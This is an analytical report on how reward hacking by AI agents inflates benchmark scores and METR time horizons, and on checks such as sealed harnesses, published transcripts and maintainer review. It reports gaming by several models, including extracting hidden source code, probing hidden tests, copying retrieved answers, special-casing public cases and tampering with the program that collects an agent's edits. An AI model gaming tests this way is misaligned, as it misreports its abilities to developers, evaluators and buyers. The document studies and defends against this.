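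Counting hacks as failures gives the solve rate, which understates a model's ability if it could have solved any of the hacked tasks legitimately. Some models in Kouremetis's security tests evidently could have. But under this rule a model can't raise its score by hacking, so developers have a reason to train models not to hack.

Counting hacks as successes gives the ordinary pass rate, which is too high unless the model could have solved all the hacked tasks without hacking. Unaudited benchmarks count hacks this way by default.

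Excluding hacked runs biases the score if models hack some kinds of task more than others. Thaman found more hacking on harder tasks, and Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard, and all 20 hacks are on hard ones. The model solves 35 of the easy tasks and 5 of the 30 hard tasks it didn't hack. At that rate of one in six, it would have solved three or four of the hacked tasks, for a total of about 43 percent. Excluding the hacked runs gives 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, because most of the excluded tasks are ones the model would have failed.

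Cursor's sealed run of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough check of the three rules for scoring hacks. Without the seal, about 55 of every 100 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 passed with a retrieved answer and 32 passed without one. That gives a score of 32 percent if hacks count as failures, 87 percent if they count as successes and 71 percent if they are excluded. Opus scored 73.0 percent in the sealed harness, so excluding hacks came closest, probably because Opus had copied answers on easy tasks as well as hard ones. The result would be different for a model that hacks only when stuck.

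The score after exclusion also depends on which runs count as hacked. For their text games, Roth and colleagues calculate a "hack-free win rate" that leaves out every game with a hack, including those the agent lost. If 10 of the 40 failures in the first example contained hacking attempts, leaving those out too would raise the score from 50 to 57 percent. The definition in *OWE-Bench* includes reverted and blocked attempts, so it would remove more runs than one limited to successful hacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that testers publish their rule for what counts as an exploit.

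### From a pass rate to a time horizon

The choice of rule can have a much larger effect on METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

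METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ)**

When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. When the curve is shallow, a modest change in the success rate on long tasks changes the horizon a lot. If the 100 attempts in the first example were all on 16-hour tasks, and *k* were 0.5 (an illustrative value), a success rate of 40 percent would give a horizon of about 7 hours, 50 percent would give 16 hours, 60 percent would give 36 and 80 percent would give 256. Raising the success rate from 40 to 60 percent would make the horizon about five times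 as long.

METR has few long tasks with which to estimate the curve. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Five take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For the new suite, METR removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to hack, but models still found ways to cheat on others.

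### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) published an estimate under each of the three rules.

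| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Excluded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | Over 270 | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, and the other two estimates lie outside the interval for the estimate made under that rule. The interval doesn't cover the possibility that the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

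METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. In May, it had put the suite's reliable range at up to 16 hours, far below the figure of over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so little data constrained the curve. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Running each task six times would normally help with this problem, because any honest attempts are direct evidence of what the model can do on that task, even if it cheats in the other runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made no honest attempts on the tasks that dropped out, which were among the ones METR most needed.

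The 11.3-hour figure at least falls within the reliable range, but METR didn't trust it either, because it depends on which cheating attempts reviewers caught and on treating all of them as failures. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon from the same model.

METR judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. This is reasonable as a broad judgement, but neither source could replace the failed measurement. The scores came from the developer, and hacks could have inflated them too. The trend indicates what a new model will probably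 be like, so it is little help in recognising a model that departs from the trend. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's later evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 also used evidence from outside the time-horizon suite. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgement mainly on one optimisation task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

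### The figures reported for GPT-5.4

A similar result for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, has weaker support. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when hacks count as failures and about 13 hours when they count as successes. The article is labelled as AI-generated and relies on figures shared by an unnamed observer. It also describes the time horizon as the time a model can operate autonomously, a misreading that METR warns against.

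The report is plausible because METR added GPT-5.4 to its published measurements on April 10, 2026, and its reviewers rescore runs in which they find hacks. But the two figures are still second-hand.

Smith concludes that hacking raised GPT-5.4's measured horizon above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was roughly 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same estimate for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The scoring rule changes which model ranks higher, but both of GPT-5.4's figures fall inside that interval, so the data can't establish which model was better under either rule.

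Smith also takes the result as a sign that Anthropic's models are more robustly aligned. But Rogero cites a METR report that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, another benchmark.

### A gain between two versions

Announcements of new models usually emphasise the improvement over the last one. Hacking can distort that improvement by a larger proportion than it distorts either score:

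**reported gain = real gain + (inflation of the new score − inflation of the old score)**

If hacking inflates the old and new models' scores equally, the reported gain doesn't change. But if it inflates the new model's score more, the difference is added to the gain, which is usually much smaller than either score.

Cursor's results for Claude Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual are a good example. These are the pass rates at maximum effort, in percent, from Jain's table.

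| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 |
| Gain from 4.6 to 4.8, in points | 14.83 | 5.97 |

Sealing the harness lowered Opus 4.8's score by a tenth and barely changed Opus 4.6's, so it removed about 60 percent of the gain between them. The gain from 4.7 to 4.8 shrank even more, from 6.36 points to 1.56, and the remaining 1.56 points could be chance.

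These percentages apply only to this comparison. At the "high" effort setting, the gain from 4.6 to 4.8 was 6.98 points in the standard harness and 4.04 in the sealed one, so 58 percent of the gain remained. Some of the lost gain may have come from legitimate uses of the internet.

For OpenAI's models, the errors were nearly equal and hardly affected the comparison. At the "xhigh" setting, both scores fell by between three and four points in the sealed harness. GPT-5.5 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 in the standard harness and 0.8 points below in the sealed one.

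When a tester can audit the attempts but can't rerun the benchmark, the gain between two models is more uncertain than either model's score. Suppose an old model has 50 clean passes and 5 hacked ones in 100 attempts, and a new model has 45 clean and 25 hacked. Without hacking, the old model would have scored between 50 and 55 percent and the new one between 45 and 70, depending on how many hacked attempts would have passed anyway. The reported gain is 15 points, but the real change could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 20.

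In this example the pass rate rises while the solve rate falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with a grader that accepts some wrong answers, treats this combination as a sign of reward hacking. That makes sense during training, when a falling solve rate means that the model is giving correct answers less often. On a benchmark, the new model may be copying repairs that it could still write itself, so a lower solve rate doesn't prove that it is less able.

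If Smith's figures are right, the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how hacks are scored. The horizon about doubled, from 5.7 to 11.3 hours, if hacks count as failures, but rose at least twentyfold, from 13 to over 270 hours, if they count as successes. Comparing the old model's 5.7 hours with the new model's 270 would give a factor of 47, most of it due to changing the scoring rule between models.

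Even when correctly calculated, equal multiples of hours can represent unequal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that their difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time they take humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

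### Rankings and models that keep to the rules

A weaker model outranks a stronger one when its extra hacked passes outnumber the stronger model's lead in honest passes. For example, a model that solves 45 tasks honestly and passes 10 more by hacking scores 55, while a stronger model that solves 50 honestly and hacks none scores 50.

Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the standard harness and last in the sealed one. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. Anyone choosing a model from the standard ranking would have passed over Opus 4.6 for several models that did worse in the sealed harness, where they had to write the repair themselves.

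The effect is worst for a model that reports a broken test instead of exploiting it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. An ordinary benchmark would record each report as a failure, so a developer who trains a model to behave this way can lose places on a leaderboard.

Counting hacks as failures removes the penalty on honest models, but it can rank a weaker, more honest model above a stronger one. That ranking may suit a buyer who wants an agent that can work unsupervised. It misleads a government trying to find out how much a model could do if someone stopped it from hacking, since the model may have been able to do the tasks legitimately.

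### Gains that survive correction

A gain can be real even if some of the runs behind it were hacks. Opus 4.8 still beat Opus 4.6 by almost six points in Cursor's sealed harness, and IQuest-Coder-V1's corrected score was still the best of the open models in its developer's comparison.

The gains on SWE-Bench Pro are larger. The best pass rate first published for its public tasks was 23.3 percent, and Opus 4.8 scored 73.0 percent in the sealed harness. That is a rise of about 50 points, and deducting any hacks from the earlier score would make it larger. The two figures come from different harnesses, and Opus may have memorized some fixes during training, but these effects would have to be very large, more than 25 points together, to account for most of the rise.

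*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time of the long-term trend changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. Hacking can change the growth rate because models differ so much in how often they hack, and the newest horizons may be the most affected.

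METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly, even though they are getting harder to measure.

A reported gain can also be too small if the old model's score is more inflated than the new one's, whether by hacks or by unfinished work. On *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, and that the held-out tests showed differences between models that didn't appear in the visible scores.

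## Checks that make a reported gain believable

Outsiders can check some AI results without trusting the developer, because the developer hands over a finished object that anyone can test. A benchmark average is much harder to check, because it summarises runs on somebody else's computers.

### From multiplying to re-running

A factorisation is the easiest result to check. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number of the kind that protects encrypted messages. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors. Finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), but a computer can confirm the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end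 in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Multiplying the factors proves that they are right, but it doesn't show how anyone found them. Earlier that month, another researcher had announced the factors of a smaller number, RSA-260, and credited "good old pencil and paper". Hall questions that claim in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. Claude adapted existing factoring software, so the factors also don't show how much of the credit belongs to the model. The result doesn't mean that larger keys will soon be broken, either. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048 is still out of reach of ordinary computers.

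A formal proof takes more work to check. Mathematicians write such proofs in languages like Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and published the proof on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper.

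The proof was too long for anyone to read, but computers could check it. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, can also have bugs, and people found several in 2026 with the help of AI. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) therefore recommends using several independent checkers. For this proof, the community also used one that Breitner had just created and formally verified. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library, then declared full confidence in the proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

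A person still has to read the twenty-odd lines that state the theorem, because a checker can't verify that they express what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The line for the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib, and others have examined it closely. The release's own lines cover a related family of functions, and two of those lines depend on a strict inequality. If the inequality allowed equality, genuine zeros of these functions would contradict the statement.

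An agent that wrote both the statement and the proof could also satisfy the checker by proving something easier than the intended result. This matters when a developer releases many results at once, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which had some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many of these cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

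To check a speed-up, an outsider needs the new code, the reference program and suitable hardware. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The replacement must give the same answers and run at least 5,000 times faster on pairs of random 300-point networks. Anyone with a copy of an agent's program could generate such networks and time both versions. The grader combines the speed-ups with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a single false timing. If one kernel is falsely timed at 150 times the normal speed and 99 others match the reference, the mean rises only to 1.05.

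Timing a program again on the same inputs can't show that it is fast on other inputs. In a task from *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python. It sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. Timing those programs again would have confirmed the gain without revealing this.

To check a benchmark average, an outsider has to rerun the benchmark and read the transcripts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) did this for nine models and nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or under $2 each. Longer tasks cost far more. Claude Fable 5.2 averages $105 per attempt on *OWE-Bench*, so repeating the model's 208 attempts would cost about $22,000, not counting hardware.

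Kapoor and colleagues found some faults that re-running alone would have missed. They used AI to help search the transcripts and saw agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face. They also found that one of their own agent programs had leaked data on an airline-booking benchmark, and threw out its results.

### What each benchmark check rules out

The quickest check is whether the score exceeds what is possible. For example, a kernel can't finish before its chip has moved the data. If 35 percent of the tasks in a pass/fail benchmark can't be passed from the instructions alone, a model using only those instructions can score at most 65 percent. A score of 80 percent then needs an explanation, which may be memorised fixes rather than hacks. *OWE-Bench* sets the top mark at an estimated engineering limit on six of its 26 tasks, but its published scores stop at 100 percent, so only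 the raw measurements could reveal an impossible result.

Running an agent that does nothing shows how many points the grader awards for no work. *OWE-Bench* confirms that an empty submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting files get the baseline score. On one design task, the baseline is the score of a program that only returns a stored public example. Agents later submitted programs like that in ten runs, and six of them earned some reward. Measured from the baseline, three of the six were worth nothing and the other three were worth 3 to 21 points. A do-nothing agent can't reveal a hack that takes effort, such as the settings file that beat SWE-bench.

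Comparing several benchmarks can expose a hack that works on only one, as it did at Poolside. The comparison should use gains rather than raw scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. Cognition, a coding company, made its SWE-2 model by further training Kimi K3, an open model. The table combines results, in percent, from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and its later FrontierCode 2.0 post.

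| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain (points) | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 5.8 | 50.9 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 4.5 | 67.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 91.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 5.8 | 55.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7 | 23.9 | 6.2 | Not listed |

Further training turned Kimi K3 into SWE-2 and added a similar number of points on all five benchmarks. A trick that worked on only one of them would not produce this pattern. SWE-2 is almost level with Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and far behind it on Terminal-Bench 4, but this difference isn't strong evidence of an inflated score, because Kimi K3 was already weak on Terminal-Bench 4. The similar gains could still come from a hack that works on many benchmarks, such as copying public fixes, and all these figures come from Cognition.

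A sealed harness rules out the known routes to published answers. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. On security tests, it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites. These limits remove tools that agents would use in real work, and CAISI accepts that some tasks need full internet access. *OWE-Bench* instead lets agents search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, before its tasks were public. Access to this search changed the average reward of five models by only 0.003 out of a maximum of 1, so sealing the harness would have had little effect on scores. The developers had chosen tasks in which the hard part is adapting known methods, so sealing could lower scores much more on other kinds of tasks.

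Tasks that are newer than the model or have stayed private also rule out fixes memorised in training. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. A lack of known faults is not reassuring if few people have been able to look for them. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", after outsiders spent years finding its problems, while it labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

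When a developer publishes its transcripts and its rule for scoring hacked runs, outsiders can count the hacks themselves and see how those runs were scored. *OWE-Bench* provides both. Its developers counted 38 runs with attempted hacks. Ten of these reused the public design examples, which the developers consider the least clear-cut kind of hack. A reader who doesn't count those ten as hacks would get 28.

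The agent also has to be told the rule. CAISI now puts its rules in a clearly marked part of the prompt. On CVE-Bench, for instance, it tells agents that they will fail if they crash the server without using the specified flaw. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews. CAISI suggests discarding hacked runs when they are rare and having a model judge mark them as failures when they are common. These two methods give different scores from the same runs, so anyone announcing a result should state which one the tester used.

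An outside evaluator rules out selective reporting by the developer but can also make mistakes, as Kapoor and colleagues did with their leaking agent. A lower outside score may also just reflect weaker agent software. When Epoch AI upgraded its agent software in February 2026, models' SWE-bench Verified scores rose significantly. It also helps to check who ran the test, because an evaluator's site can include other groups' results. The FrontierCode 1.1 scores on Epoch AI's site, for example, come from Cognition.

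### Whether repairs work

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws that BenchJack had exploited in ten benchmarks. After one round of patches, the original attacks almost always failed. The researchers then used BenchJack to search for new attacks and found that the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four of the benchmarks.

The researchers put AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of tasks that could be hacked fell below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper gives the starting share as near 100 percent, which is right for all but AgentBench. AgentBench started at about 33 percent and was the only benchmark on which BenchJack had failed to hack most tasks.

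Wang and colleagues attribute the lasting repairs to good initial design, including strong separation between the agent and the grader. Patches did little for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the agent's code can interfere with the grading, and the researchers conclude that such benchmarks need to be redesigned. They offer developers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions to use before release.

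A hackable share of zero means only that BenchJack found no working attack. Claude Code ran both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws. A patch can also make a grader reject honest work, which the hackable share doesn't measure.

*OWE-Bench* shows how a grader designed to be separate from the agent holds up in ordinary use. The grader runs offline, away from the agent's workspace, collects only the files named in the task, and uses its own clean copy of the checking code. Before accepting a task, the developers told agents to raise their scores without doing the work, in some cases with access to the grader's source code.

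In the audit published in November 2026, language models read every run and people checked every hack included in the count. Attempts appeared in 38 runs, or 1.3 percent of the total, and tampering never raised a score. A model called Inkling tried to hide edits outside the permitted folders by altering the program that collects an agent's changes, but the grader used a clean copy of that program. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to guess the random numbers behind the hidden cases and failed. In seven runs, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special shortcuts for the public MicroPython functions, and all seven failed the hidden checks. The developers acknowledge that finding no attempts by a model doesn't prove there were none.

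The choice of test cases affected scores far more than the hacks did, which hardly changed any model's average. On the 21 tasks where the developers could make the comparison, agents scored 18 points higher on the test cases they could see than on the hidden ones. Much of that difference comes from honest work that fails to generalise. Grading on the visible cases would have moved Gemini 4 Argon from eighth place to fifth.

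### Work a maintainer would accept

A score can pass all these checks even when the work isn't good enough to use. METR (2026) had maintainers review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. The agents could not revise their patches after feedback, which human programmers can normally do.

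FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, makes this standard part of the grade. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They set criteria for correctness and design. Some criteria are "blocking", and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent may have to fix both to pass.

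In 80 percent of FrontierCode's tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own fix, often because reviewers found cases that the fix had missed, so copying the published fix may not earn full marks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version's rate of false positives, or wrongly accepted solutions, was 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

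Written criteria only approximate a maintainer's decision, and METR's 68 percent figure shows how much those decisions vary. Cognition also sells a coding agent and ranks its own model on the benchmark, but it published a poor result for that model. The model's score fell from 50.0 percent on version 1.1 to 23.9 percent on version 2.0, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6 to 45.5 percent. The new tasks are harder, so these drops don't show that the old scores came from hacks.

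### Checking a 15-point gain

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 70 percent on a public benchmark of 500 coding tasks, up from the old model's 55 percent. This example and the results of the checks below are invented.

| Check | New model (%) | Old model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Old model re-run in the same harness | 70 | 59 | 11 |
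| Hacked passes counted as failures | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Both models re-run in a sealed harness | 66 | 58 | 8 |
| 100 new private tasks | 52 | 45 | 7 |
| Changes a maintainer would merge | 33 | 29 | 4 |

Chance can't easily explain a 15-point gain on 500 tasks, because the margin of error for the difference is about six points. Reviewers estimate that a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass from the instructions alone, so the highest honest score is 90 percent, and the new score of 70 percent is below it. If 35 percent of the tasks had been impossible, the limit would have been 65 percent and the new score would have needed explaining. An agent that does nothing passes 4 percent of the tasks, which inflates both models' scores equally and leaves the gain unchanged.

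The developer took the old model's score from last year's announcement. When an outside evaluator ran the old model with the new agent software, the model scored 59 percent, so four points of the gain came from the software.

The developer then publishes the transcripts, and reviewers find 50 hacked passes by the new model and 10 by the old one. Counting these as failures reduces the gain from 11 points to 3. Either model might have solved some of those tasks without hacking, so the real gain could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Re-running both models in a sealed harness gives a gain of 8 points. If the gain in the re-run had stayed at 11, the hacks would have made no difference to the comparison.

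The gain on the private tasks is 7 points, but with only 100 tasks the margin of error is about 14 points, so this result alone is consistent with no gain. Rises of 6 and 9 points on two other benchmarks would make the 8-point gain more believable. If those scores don't change, the evaluator should look for memorised fixes or a leak despite the seal. If maintainers would merge half of each model's passing solutions from the sealed run, the gain in usable code is about 4 points.

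If the developer had refused to publish transcripts or let anyone else run the model, readers would have only the first row of the table. They would know that the pass rate had risen, but not how much of the rise came from better programming. A company thinking of buying the model would have to test it on its own code.
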